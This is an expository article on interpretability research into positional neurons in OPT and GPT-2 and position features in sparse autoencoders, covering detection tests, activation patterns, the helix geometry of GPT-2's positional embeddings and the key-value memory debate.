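# Positional neurons in language models and the position features found by sparse autoencoders

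## What are positional neurons and position features?

Positional neurons are units inside a transformer language model, the type of neural network behind GPT-2 and most later text generators. Their activation depends mainly on a token's position in the input and hardly at all on what the text says. A token is the unit of text the model processes, usually a word or part of one. Position features behave the same way, but they belong to a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers fit to a language model's internal activations.

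OPT-125M, a small open model from Meta, has a clear example of a positional neuron in its second layer (block 1, counting from 0). On 2,048 tokens of Wikipedia, the neuron is active over certain ranges of positions and inactive between them. It is active over the same ranges on mathematics exercises or computer code. Ten neurons in that layer behave this way. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), the first systematic study of positional neurons, found that the ten have similar ranges shifted along the text, so that together they cover every position and none is redundant.

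### What a neuron reads and writes

A transformer looks up a vector for each token, called the token embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its output to the token's vector rather than replacing it, and this running sum is called the token's residual stream. The residual stream initially represents the current token, and its final value determines the probabilities for the next token. GPT-2 small has 12 blocks and a residual stream of 768 numbers per token.

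Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write the MLP as

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is the residual stream vector after a normalisation step, W_in and W_out are learned matrices, b_in and b_out are learned biases, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number separately. Between the two matrices GPT-2 small has 3,072 numbers, and each of these is a neuron. Neuron j takes the dot product of x with its own row of W_in, adds its bias and applies σ:

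a_j = σ(w_in,j · x + b_in,j)

The neuron then adds a_j times its own column of W_out to the residual stream. The input weights therefore determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine how it affects the rest of the model. In a positional neuron, the dot product varies considerably with position and little with the token or its context. Voita and colleagues found that the outputs of strong positional neurons do not seem to correspond to any meaningful set of next words.

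Whether a neuron is "active" depends on σ. OPT uses ReLU, which turns every negative number into zero, so an inactive neuron adds nothing. GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that lets small negative values through, so "active" has to be defined by convention. Gurnee and colleagues count a neuron as active when its value is above zero.

The nonlinearity is also the reason for studying neurons one at a time. The choice of coordinates in the residual stream is arbitrary, because rotating all its vectors and the surrounding weights to match would give the same model, apart from details of normalisation. This is not true of the layer of neurons, where σ acts on each coordinate separately and a rotation before σ changes the result. That gives some reason to expect training to align meaningful properties with single neurons.

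That is only a tendency. Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that differ only in their random starting weights, and looked for neurons whose counterparts in the other four were closer than a random rotation of the layer would give. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons met this criterion. Positional neurons were among them, which suggests that training regularly produces them.

### How word order enters the model

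A positional neuron needs information about position, and attention in its basic form supplies very little. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's residual stream. For the current token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token so far, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights. No step refers to position, so the first attention layer gives the same output at "today" in "the dog bit the man today" and "the man bit the dog today". It has the same collection of vectors to work with in both sentences, and a weighted sum does not depend on the order of its terms.

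GPT-2 and OPT solve this with learned positional embeddings. The model keeps a table with one trained vector for each position (1,024 of them in GPT-2) and adds the right one to the token embedding before the first block:

x = E[token] + P[position]

Position is then in the residual stream from the outset, and any neuron can pick it up with a dot product.

Most current models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, instead. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) calls it the predominant method and lists the LLaMA, PaLM and DeepSeek families among its users. RoPE acts inside each attention head and leaves the token embeddings unchanged. It divides the coordinates of a query or key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. In the version in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), pair i of a token at position m turns by m·θ_i, where θ_i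 = 10000^(−2i/d) and d is the number of coordinates. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token. With 64 coordinates, the last pair turns by about 0.00013 radians per token, so some pairs register small differences in position and others only large ones.

Write R_m for the whole rotation at position m. The transpose of a rotation is the same rotation backwards, so the score between a query q at position m and a key k at position n is

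(R_m q) · (R_n k) = qᵀ R_mᵀ R_n k = qᵀ R_(n−m) k

For fixed q and k, the score depends only on the difference between the two positions, so moving both tokens 500 places further on does not change it. Some models rotate only some of the coordinates in each head. Pythia, a family of open research models, applies RoPE to a quarter of them.

RoPE gives attention the distance between tokens but puts no position vector into the residual stream. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) also draws this contrast between GPT-2 and LLaMA. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) used probes to predict a token's position in a 512-token input from its internal vector. At layer 0, the probes explained 99 per cent of the variance in a model with absolute position embeddings and 10 per cent in a model with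 RoPE. They explained no more than 32 per cent at any layer of the RoPE model.

Those were encoders, however, in which every token can attend to the text on both sides. In GPT-2, OPT and other text generators, a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token can attend to one vector and the thousandth to a thousand, and a model can in principle use this difference to infer each token's position. This matters most for NoPos models, which have no position encoding. Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter NoPos model, and it still developed positional neurons.

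### From neurons to features

Few neurons are as tidy as the ten in OPT-125M. Many respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret singly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to get round this by describing the model's activations in other units. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, set out the standard form:

f(x) = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

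x̂ = W_dec · f(x) + b_dec

The input x is now an activation vector that the researcher has recorded from the language model, often from the residual stream. The first line, the encoder, converts it into a much longer list of numbers f(x), none of them negative and nearly all of them zero. The second line, the decoder, tries to rebuild x from that list. Training reduces the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² while keeping f(x) sparse. One way to do this is to add a penalty to the loss:

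loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (sparsity penalty on f(x))

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Another is to build sparsity into σ itself. The TopK variant, for instance, keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero.

Each entry of f(x), together with its column of W_dec, is a feature (Sun and colleagues call it a "latent"), and the features together form the SAE's dictionary. A dictionary usually has far more features than the vector it describes has entries. Chughtai and Lau (2024), in *Understanding Positional Features in Layer 0 SAEs*, worked with 24,576 features for the 768 numbers at the input of GPT-2 small and found that some respond to position alone.

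The encoder computes a feature's activation the way a neuron computes its own, with a dot product, a bias and a nonlinearity. Researchers can therefore plot both against position, and the two plots may look much alike. But a neuron is part of the language model. It learned its weights as the model was trained to predict text, and it adds its output to the residual stream whenever it is active. A feature belongs to a dictionary fitted to the model's activations afterwards. The dictionary doesn't change how the model runs, and a second dictionary with a different size or sparsity penalty may divide the same activations into different features.

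A position feature shows that activations vary with position in a way that helps to reconstruct them, whereas a positional neuron shows that the model itself computes something from position and writes a result. Neither finding shows that later layers use this information. Testing that requires an intervention, such as removing the neuron and observing how the model's predictions change.

### What "position" can mean

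In the definitions above, position means absolute position, the index of a token counted from the start of the model's input. Two other quantities are easy to confuse with it.

RoPE supplies attention with the distance between two tokens, but a neuron can respond to this distance even in a model that has only absolute embeddings. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* describes one such neuron, number 1168 in the first MLP of GPT-2 small. An attention head in the same block spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current token and all earlier copies of it. If a word appears at positions 200 and 500, the head's output at position 500 contains about half of each position's embedding. The head's contribution to neuron 1168 falls steadily as position rises, so mixing in an earlier position raises the neuron's input, and the increase is larger when the copy is further back.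 By the post's estimate, copies that are on average 100 tokens back raise the input by about 1.0.

Neuron 1168 is not a positional neuron, since it needs a repeated word. It could still look like one if we only averaged its activation at each position. An earlier copy of a word cannot appear 100 tokens back until the text is more than 100 tokens long, so the neuron is rarely active near the start of any text. Identifying a positional neuron therefore also requires measuring how much its activation varies between different texts at the same position.

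The other quantity is position within a unit of text, such as a sentence, paragraph or line. Token 700 of an article may be the first token of its sentence. This count restarts at every boundary, and the model has to recognise the boundaries from the text, whereas a positional embedding supplies the absolute index directly. Sun and colleagues distinguished these counts in Google's Gemma 2 2B by comparing each feature with the distance from the last full stop, the last newline and the start of the input. They found features that follow each distance, but likened only those that follow distance from the start of the input to the positional neurons of earlier work. The counts overlap because a new paragraph normally begins a new sentence, and they all agree in the opening sentence of a text. Models may well construct other schemes, such as counting words instead of tokens. In *Tiny Mech Interp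 Projects*, Nanda expects computations on such schemes to make up a sizable part of a model's processing.

### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many models place a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token at the start of every input. GPT-2 uses its end-of-text marker for this purpose. Because the token is always at position 0, a neuron that responds only to it will be active at position 0 and inactive everywhere else, in every text. The neuron therefore appears to depend perfectly on position, even though it is detecting one particular token.

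Such neurons are common. Gurnee and colleagues counted 105 of them and treated them separately from positional neurons. Voita and colleagues excluded the BOS token when they searched for neurons that detect particular words, because it accounts for most of the activations of many neurons. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* also omits position 0 from its plots because it is a constant outlier.

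Models probably have so much of this machinery because attention heads use the BOS token, at position 0, as a default target. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing useful to retrieve must still attend to something, and heads often put all their attention on BOS. In GPT-2 medium, the vector that the median head retrieves from BOS is 19.4 times smaller than the average for other tokens, so attending to BOS effectively switches the head off. Some neurons regulate how much a head attends to BOS, though they need not respond to position themselves. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the contribution of neuron 3594 in block 4 from the input to a head in block 5, the head attended less to BOS and its output grew.

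In ordinary inputs, the BOS token is always at position 0, so a neuron's activation there cannot show whether it responds to the token or the position. Researchers can exclude position 0 and check whether the neuron still distinguishes between the remaining positions. The positional neurons in OPT-125M do, across the whole 2,048-token input.

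## How are positional neurons found, and how do they vary across layers and models?

Voita and colleagues came across positional neurons while studying dead neurons, which never activate on any text. They ran the OPT models over more than 20 million tokens and recorded only whether each neuron was active at each token. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of neurons were never active. Some other neurons were active only at the first few positions, across very different kinds of text. The team then searched OPT models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters for neurons whose activation depends on position.

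### A test for dependence on position

The search used texts of exactly 2,048 tokens, the longest input OPT accepts, from three sources: Wikipedia, mathematics exercises and computer code. Because every text has the full length, every position occurs equally often. For each neuron, Voita and colleagues calculated the activation frequency at each position, which is the share of texts in which the neuron is active there. Call this f_p at position p, and write f for the neuron's frequency over all positions together. The test is the mutual information between the neuron's activity and the position:

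I(act, pos) = (1/T) · Σ_p [ f_p · log(f_p / f) + (1 − f_p) · log((1 − f_p) / (1 − f)) ]

T is 2,048, and the sum runs over all positions. A term counts as zero if the frequency multiplying its logarithm is zero.

The formula is easier to read in another form. Let H(f) = −f · log f − (1 − f) · log(1 − f). This is the uncertainty about whether a neuron with frequency f is active. It is zero when f is 0 or 1 and greatest when f is one half. Since f is the average of all the f_p, the mutual information equals

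I(act, pos) = H(f) − (1/T) · Σ_p H(f_p)

The score measures how much knowing the position reduces our uncertainty about whether the neuron is active. It is high if the neuron is active at some positions and inactive at others, and this pattern is similar across texts. At positions where the neuron is active in some texts but not in others, H(f_p) is large, which lowers the score.

Voita and colleagues classed a neuron as positional if its mutual information exceeded 0.05. They don't specify the base of the logarithm in the main text or in the appendix that derives the formula. The table below uses natural logarithms, which give the result in nats. Its figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from the paper.

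| Behaviour of the neuron over 2,048 positions | f | I in nats | Above 0.05? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active at exactly half the positions, in every text | 0.5 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Active in 80% of texts at half the positions, and in 20% at the rest | 0.5 | 0.19 | Yes |
| Active in 60% of texts at half the positions, and in 40% at the rest | 0.5 | 0.02 | No |
| Active only at the first 10 positions, in every text | 0.005 | 0.03 | No |
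| Active only at the BOS token, in every text | 0.0005 | 0.004 | No |

For the neuron in the top row, each position contributes ln(1/0.5) = ln 2, or about 0.69, which is the highest possible score. For the neuron with frequencies of 0.6 and 0.4, each position contributes 0.6 · ln 1.2 + 0.4 · ln 0.8, which is about 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020. For the neuron that is active only at the first 10 positions, each of those positions contributes ln(2048/10), or about 5.3, but the other 2,038 contribute almost nothing, so the average over the whole text is 0.03. Using base-2 logarithms would raise every score by 44 per cent but would not change any of the five verdicts.

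The threshold is low for neurons that are active about half the time, at only 7 per cent of the maximum. Such a neuron passes with frequencies of about 0.66 on one half of the text and 0.34 on the other. A neuron with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2 passes easily, although at each position one text in five departs from the pattern. Some of the selected neurons may therefore also depend considerably on the text.

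The test is much stricter with neurons that are active only at the start. With the threshold in nats, such a neuron must cover at least the first 18 positions to pass, even if it behaves identically in every text. The search therefore probably misses many neurons of the kind that prompted it. The strictness is also useful, because it excludes neurons that respond only to the BOS token without any special treatment.

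Chance is unlikely to have produced many false positives. With N texts, random variation gives a neuron whose activation doesn't depend on position a score of roughly 1/(2N) nats. That is 0.05 with 10 texts, which would reach the threshold, but only 0.0005 with 1,000. The study used over 5 million tokens for everything except its work on dead neurons. That is enough for about 2,400 full-length texts, although the search for positional neurons used only some of them.

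A more serious limitation is that the test measures only whether a neuron is active, not how strongly. If a neuron were active at every position and its activation rose steadily from the first token to the last, it would indicate position better than any on/off signal could. But its frequency would be 1 everywhere, so its mutual information would be zero.

### Four activation patterns

Voita and colleagues classified the selected neurons by plotting activation frequency against position. In oscillatory neurons, the frequency rises and falls several times as position increases. In the clearest cases, it alternates between 0 and 1, so the neuron is active exactly when the position falls within certain ranges, regardless of the text.

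Other neurons have activation frequencies that reach both 0 and 1 without oscillating. Most of these are active only before a certain position or only after it. Another group reaches just one of the two values, so position fully determines whether these neurons are active in one range and only partly determines it elsewhere. For example, a neuron might never be active in the first 300 positions and then be active in some texts but not others.

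The remaining neurons depend strongly on position but have no range in which the frequency stays at 0 or 1. They typically have lower mutual information than the others. Neurons in this group could also most easily pass the test for some reason other than position. For example, a neuron that detects repeated words, like number 1168 in GPT-2 small, might pass because repetition becomes more common as a text goes on.

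Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. If the pattern includes an extreme, the frequency in the relevant ranges is exactly 0 or 1 in the strong version and only close to 0 or 1 in the weak version. In the remaining group, a pattern is strong if the frequency at one position predicts the frequency at neighbouring positions well, which produces a thin, smooth curve. Weak patterns in this group produce a thick, noisy band.

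The ten positional neurons in block 1 of OPT-125M are all strongly oscillatory. Their combined on/off pattern changes whenever one of them switches on or off. If each neuron switched six times over the text (a number invented for illustration), all at different points, the 60 switches would divide the text into 61 stretches averaging about 34 tokens. The combined pattern would then narrow a token's position down to a few dozen possibilities, provided that no pattern occurred twice. Neurons with shifted ranges are therefore more useful together than ten copies of one neuron, which would all switch at the same points.

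Voita and colleagues conclude that the oscillatory neurons, together with those that mark wider ranges, let the model derive a token's absolute position rather accurately. They infer this from the plots and did not measure how accurately positions can be predicted from the neurons' activations.

### Two rises and falls through the layers

Voita and colleagues found that positional neurons are unevenly distributed across the depth of the OPT models. From the bottom block up, their number rises and then falls within roughly the first third of the model, then rises and falls again over the remaining two thirds. The upper part has many positional neurons, but their patterns are weaker.

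The mix of patterns also changes across layers. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes are prominent in the lower layers, and oscillatory neurons are prominent in the upper layers. In the models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes become less important in higher layers.

The lower group lies in the same part of the network as most of the dead neurons and the neurons that detect particular words or short phrases. From this, Voita and colleagues hypothesized that OPT uses position locally in early blocks, to detect short patterns of words, and more globally in later blocks, to handle longer contexts and help encode meaning. The only evidence so far is that the lower group and the phrase detectors occur at similar depths. A direct test would remove the lower group and check whether the phrase detectors stop working.

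A similar decline towards the top layers occurs in other models. A model has to turn its representation of the current token into a prediction, and the token's position is eventually of little use for that. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* reports a loss of position information in an encoder with absolute position embeddings. According to its table of results, probes explained 97 per cent of the variance in position at layer 2, 82 per cent at layer 4 and 24 per cent at layer 5, the last layer (the text gives 34 per cent for layer 5). The paper attributes the drop at least partly to the training objective, which was to fill in masked words.

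The number of positional neurons in a block does not measure how much positional information the block receives. OPT's positional embedding stays in the residual stream unless a later layer cancels it, so a block with few positional neurons may still receive accurate information about position. Positional neurons show where the MLP layers respond to that information.

### Larger models have no oscillatory neurons

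The oscillatory pattern is the most common in OPT models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters. Larger models don't have it and have the broader patterns instead. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the patterns shift again, from neurons that reach both extremes to neurons that reach only one. All these models use learned absolute positional embeddings, so a change of encoding cannot explain the differences.

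Voita and colleagues take this to mean that small models encode absolute position more accurately, while large ones probably rely on something more meaningful. They link this to earlier findings that absolute position encoding makes models worse at generalising to longer reasoning problems.

The counts could also mean that larger models spread the same information about position over more neurons, which the test would miss because it examines each neuron separately. For example, a neuron that is active in 60 per cent of texts in the first half of the input and 40 per cent in the second scores 0.02 and fails. But if a model had 100 such neurons with independent errors, a majority vote among them would identify the correct half about 98 per cent of the time, even though the search would find no positional neurons in that model. Deciding between the two explanations would require predicting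 position from whole layers of neurons in small and large OPT models and comparing the accuracy.

Unlike the other OPT models, OPT-350M applies normalisation after its attention and MLP layers rather than before. It has no dead neurons, and its neurons are not specialised for a few words as those of the other models are. It still has positional neurons, so they evidently do not require the sparse early layers in which they occur in the other models.

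### Oscillatory neurons appear late in training

To see when the patterns develop, Voita and colleagues trained a 125-million-parameter model with the standard OPT set-up on OpenWebText, a public recreation of GPT-2's training data. It has 3 billion tokens, compared with 180 billion for the original OPT models. They examined the model after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 training batches. Strong positional patterns were present at all three points, but oscillatory neurons were present only after 300,000 batches.

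They conclude that learning absolute position takes longer than learning the broader distinctions. This order makes sense because a neuron that separates the beginning of the text from the rest needs only one boundary, while an oscillatory neuron needs several. But the result comes from one training run at one model size. The largest OPT models were trained on 180 billion tokens and still have no oscillatory neurons, so long training is not sufficient.

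In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) tracked a broader class, universal neurons, through the training of five GPT-2 small models with different random starting weights. A neuron is universal if it has a close counterpart in another of the five models. Universal neurons made up 4.7 per cent of all neurons after 100,000 steps and 5.7 per cent after 300,000, and over 80 per cent of those present at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The study did not sort universal neurons by what they respond to, so it does not show whether positional neurons follow the same trends.

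### Positional neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues provide the best evidence that positional neurons also occur outside OPT. They applied the mutual-information test to GPT-2 models and found similar results, even though these models use GELU where OPT uses ReLU. The neurons' activations vary with position in a variety of patterns, and the neurons are concentrated in blocks 0 to 2.

Unlike an activation frequency, their plots also show the neuron's mean activation at each position and how much the activation varies between texts, drawn as a band one standard deviation wide around the mean.

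Gurnee and colleagues matched neurons across five models trained from different random seeds, using the correlation of their activations over 100 million tokens. They called a neuron universal if its correlations with its best matches in the other four models exceeded the random-rotation baseline by more than 0.5 on average. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.27 per cent) met this criterion. In GPT-2 small, 4.16 per cent did, including at least 20 positional neurons.

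A positional neuron can correlate highly with a neuron in another model only if both are active at much the same positions. The universal positional neurons must therefore have similar ranges from one training run to the next. Random starting weights could not cause this similarity, so the explanation must be something the five models share, such as the architecture, the data or the training procedure.

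OPT has a second group of positional neurons in its upper layers, but the GPT-2 results do not show one, possibly because the patterns in the upper group are weaker. Gurnee and colleagues studied positional neurons in a survey of universal neurons, and weak patterns would be less likely to correlate strongly across models trained from different random seeds. They also computed the correlations on texts of 512 tokens, half of GPT-2's maximum, so they could not detect patterns beyond that length. Or the two families of models may differ in this respect.

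### Why would a model compute what its embedding could store?

Gurnee and colleagues point out that it is odd for GPT-2 to have positional neurons, since it already has a table of positional embeddings. The table can store any function of position, including a nonlinear one. If a direction in the residual stream should be large at positions 200 to 300 and zero elsewhere, training could put those values directly into the table. They would then be the same in every text, whereas a neuron's activation varies somewhat with the content.

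They noticed the same oddity in unigram neurons, which respond to one word and are also most common in the first blocks. They suggest that the token embedding lacks room for everything worth knowing about a token, and that the model uses neurons to create an "extended" embedding with a higher capacity. The same explanation could also apply to position. In GPT-2 small, 1,024 position vectors share 768 dimensions with the embeddings of 50,257 tokens, so anything the positional table adds in one direction may interfere with what a token embedding stores there. But the extended embedding is a proposal about words, and nobody has shown that GPT-2's positional table is short of room.

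Another possible reason is timing. The attention heads in block 0 receive the whole positional embedding, but a positional neuron in that block adds its output only after those heads have run. Unlike the embedding, the neuron can therefore give later blocks a signal for a certain range of positions without also giving it to the first attention layer. This would help if later blocks need the signal and the first attention layer works better without it.

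The neurons could also be left over from an earlier stage of training. Gurnee and colleagues list this among several possible explanations for a related puzzle, the many near-duplicate neurons in GPT-2. A neuron may have been useful at first and stayed after the embedding took over its function. The training results from OPT count against this for oscillatory neurons, which appear late, long after the embedding has begun to train.

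Finally, some of the neurons may encode more than position. The same list includes the possibility that apparent duplicates respond alike to common inputs but differently to rare ones. Similarly, a positional neuron could combine position with an uncommon feature of the text, which would barely change its activation frequency. An embedding table could not replace such a neuron, because the table has no access to the text. The OPT neurons that reach only one extreme are plausible candidates, since the text clearly affects them outside a certain range.

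These explanations are compatible with one another, and no experiment has yet distinguished between them. One could, for example, replace each positional neuron's output at each position with its average at that position and see whether the model's predictions get worse. If they did, the output's variation with content would matter, and a table indexed by position could not replace the neurons. The puzzle arises only for models with learned positional embeddings, because a NoPos model, which also develops positional neurons, has no table in which to store their output.

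### The dispute over key-value memories

Positional neurons are also relevant to the wider question of what MLP layers do. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) give a common answer in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, where they treat each neuron as a memory entry. The neuron's input weights are the key, which responds to some pattern in the text, and its output weights are the value, which raises the probability of tokens likely to come next. For example, a key might respond to descriptions of a period of time that end in "a", and its value would then raise the probability of "while".

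To test the idea about keys, Geva and colleagues sampled 160 neurons from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 text fragments that activated it most and asked graduate students in language processing to find patterns in them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. The patterns accounted for 65 to 80 per cent of the fragments, depending on the layer. In lower layers, a neuron's fragments often ended with the same word, while in upper layers they tended to share a topic, such as television programmes.

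The evidence about values is more limited. Geva and colleagues multiplied each neuron's output weights by the model's output embedding, which turns them into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. They checked whether the most probable token matched the one that followed the text fragment that activated the neuron most strongly. The tokens almost never matched in blocks 0 to 9, which they count as layers 1 to 10. From block 10 the match rate rose to 3.5 per cent, compared with 0.0004 per cent for a random guess.

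Some neurons in OPT fit this account. Voita and colleagues found 5,351 neurons in the 66-billion-parameter model that respond only to a few tokens, usually variants of one word. One responds to several spellings of "title" and makes "holder" more likely as the next token. It also makes "title" itself less likely, and over 80 per cent of these neurons similarly suppress the tokens that activate them. The original account did not include this suppression, but the neurons still match a pattern in the text to a set of next tokens.

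Strong positional neurons have input weights that respond to position whatever the text is, and output weights that do not seem to correspond to a meaningful set of next tokens. Voita and colleagues conclude that MLP layers can work in ways that do not fit the key-value view, and that the role of these layers is still poorly understood.

One half of this argument is weaker than the other, because an uninterpretable output is normal for a neuron in an early block and does not distinguish positional neurons from the others there. Geva and colleagues had already reported that values and next tokens hardly ever agree in the lower layers. They suggested that these layers may represent information in a different space, in which case reading their weights with the output embedding produces nothing sensible.

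The argument about keys is based on Geva and colleagues' finding of a textual pattern for every neuron they sampled. This finding is compatible with the positional neurons that Voita and colleagues later found in OPT. Geva and colleagues had divided the training data into sentences to make annotation easier, and hardly any sentence is long enough to activate a neuron that responds only between positions 700 and 900. They also asked the students to classify patterns as recurring phrases or recurring topics, so position was not among the categories. They sampled only 10 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer, so they would probably have missed a small group of positional neurons anyway.

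The key-value view could cover positional neurons by counting position as another kind of pattern, but that would make the view much weaker. If a key can respond to anything and a value can write anything, the description is true of all MLP layers by construction and no longer predicts what the neurons will be like.

Much recent work uses the term in this weaker sense. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, still describes MLP layers as "often conceptualized" as key-value memories, in which one matrix detects patterns and the other writes the result. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Ye, Suzuki and colleagues treat every neuron's activation as a feature and its output weights as the feature's direction. On a standard set of benchmarks, the neurons scored in about the same range as SAE features.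 In one layer of Gemma 2 2B, for example, classifiers using a few neurons identified properties such as sentiment with 83 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent for SAE features. This approach works equally well whether a neuron responds to a word or to a range of positions. Positional neurons are evidence against the stronger claim, that keys match text and values predict the next token, but only for a small minority of neurons.

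### Newer models and the missing causal test

Unlike OPT and GPT-2, most current models use RoPE, which adds no position vector to the input for early neurons to respond to. Gurnee and colleagues included Pythia-160M, which uses RoPE, in their comparison of universal neurons, and 1.26 per cent of its neurons qualified as universal. But all the positional neurons they report come from GPT-2.

The neurons themselves have changed as well. According to *Prox* (2026), gated units have largely replaced ReLU and GELU layers, and Qwen3, Llama 3 and Mistral all use a version with the name SwiGLU. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) gives the activation of a single SwiGLU neuron as

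SwiGLU(x_gate, x_in) = Swish(x_gate) · x_in

Here x_gate and x_in are dot products of the residual stream with two sets of input weights, and Swish is a smooth function similar to GELU. The neuron multiplies its output weights by the result, which can be positive or negative.

This makes it less clear what "active" means. Position could determine whether the gate is open while the text determines the size and sign of the output. A test based only on the gate's sign would then classify the neuron as positional, even though its effect on the residual stream would depend mostly on the text. In another neuron, the roles could be reversed. The test that Voita and colleagues applied to OPT would therefore need a new definition of activity, or a measure based on the full activation value.

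No one appears to have published a comparable count of positional neurons in newer models by late 2026. Existing large surveys of neurons have other aims. For example, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that cause a particular behaviour, such as suppressing a token or making a verb agree with its subject, and uses a language model to sort the groups into eight broad classes. A search based on behaviour would find positional neurons only if they recognisably affected the output.

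The main open question from the work on OPT and GPT-2 is whether positional neurons have any such effect. Voita and colleagues relied entirely on activation statistics and output weights, and did not remove any neurons. Gurnee and colleagues intervened on other neurons in GPT-2, including some that regulate attention to the BOS token, but identified the positional ones from their activations alone. Nandan and colleagues removed all the universal neurons of GPT-2 small together and found that its predictions changed substantially, but they did not test the positional neurons separately.

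## Why does a single neuron or feature respond to a range of positions?

A neuron in block 0 of GPT-2 receives the token's position t as a vector, the positional embedding P[t]. Its input from that vector is the dot product w · P[t], where w is the neuron's row of input weights. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors, this product changes gradually along the text, so it stays above the neuron's threshold for a stretch of positions, and the neuron is active throughout. SAE features respond to ranges for the same reason, since the encoder also takes a dot product and applies a threshold. The width of the stretches, and whether they repeat, depends on how the position vectors are arranged.

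### The helix in GPT-2's positional embeddings

Training arranges GPT-2's position vectors along a smooth curve, although nothing in the architecture makes neighbouring vectors similar. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. For GPT-2 small's position vectors, the first three directions account for about 90 per cent of the variance, and the vectors form a helix in those three dimensions. The first hundred or so positions deviate somewhat from the helix.

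The remaining dimensions also contain information about position. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* averaged activations from GPT-2's intermediate blocks and plotted every pair of the first six components. All 15 plots show a clear pattern across positions. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* (Song and Zhong, 2024) estimated that about 15 dimensions stand out from noise at GPT-2's input. It also reports a stable rank (the total variance divided by the variance in the largest direction) of 2.05, so the largest direction has 49 per cent of the variance. GPT-2's positional table thus has a few large dimensions and about a dozen much smaller ones.

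A neuron can use these vectors only if the token embeddings do not mask them. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, found that token and positional embeddings are almost orthogonal. The largest cosine similarity between them is 0.15, and it involves one of the vocabulary's few glitch tokens. A neuron whose weights point along the positional directions therefore gets little input from the token embedding.

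Gibson also found that the lengths of the position vectors vary only moderately after the first 100 positions, in GPT-2 small, medium and large. This matters because of the normalisation step before each layer. Leaving out constants, that step divides the sum E[token] + P[t] by its own length. For orthogonal vectors, the length is

√(|E[token]|² + |P[t]|²)

If |P[t]| is roughly constant, the divisor depends on the token but hardly on the position. A token with a long embedding then shrinks the positional signal by the same factor at every position. This may slightly narrow or widen a neuron's range, but it does not move the centre.

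Learned positional embeddings do not always form such a simple curve. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* compared two encoders. One keeps position in 48 dimensions reserved for it, where two components account for 94.1 per cent of the variance and consist almost entirely of slow waves. In the baseline model, the first two components account for only 23.4 per cent of the variance and are dominated by fast waves. A neuron that took a dot product with those components would get an input that jumps between neighbouring positions, so it should not respond to unbroken ranges of positions. No one has checked this in the baseline model's neurons.

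### What a threshold does to a circle

Two dimensions of a helix trace out a circle. Suppose that the position vectors go round it once every P positions, where P now stands for a number and not for the embedding table:

p(t) = (cos(2πt/P), sin(2πt/P))

A unit tuned to position t0 has weights that point towards p(t0). By the formula for the cosine of a difference, the dot product of the two vectors is cos(2π(t − t0)/P). After subtracting a threshold b and applying ReLU, the activation is

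a(t) = ReLU(cos(2π(t − t0)/P) − b)

The unit is active wherever the cosine exceeds b, which means at all positions closer to t0 than (P/2π) · arccos b. The width of the whole range is

width = (P/π) · arccos b

For example, if P = 300 and b = 0.8 (values invented for illustration), arccos b is about 0.644, so the range is about 61 positions wide and repeats every 300 positions. If t0 is 100, the unit is active from 70 to 130, from 370 to 430, from 670 to 730, and from 970 to the end of a 1,024-token context.

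A window of 128 tokens can contain at most one of the same unit's ranges, because the gaps between them are 239 positions long. For 112 of the 300 possible values of t0, the window contains none, and the unit would appear dead. A researcher who used only short texts could not tell a periodic unit from one with a single range. An SAE trained on 128-token texts never receives activations from the later ranges, and the one that Chughtai and Lau examined fails beyond that length.

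The formula also explains why a unit would not respond to only one position. The cosine at the positions next to t0 is still 0.99978, so the threshold would have to lie between that value and 1, and the activation could never exceed about 0.0002. Even a slight contribution from the token embedding would outweigh that. A unit that responds to a wide range has a much larger margin. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the cosine at the centre exceeds the threshold by 0.2.

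Ten units of this kind, with their centres 30 positions apart, would cover the whole circle, and about two would be active at any position. This arrangement resembles the ten neurons in block 1 of OPT-125M, which have similar ranges at different offsets. But the ten units could not distinguish position 100 from position 400, because both fall at the same point on the circle.

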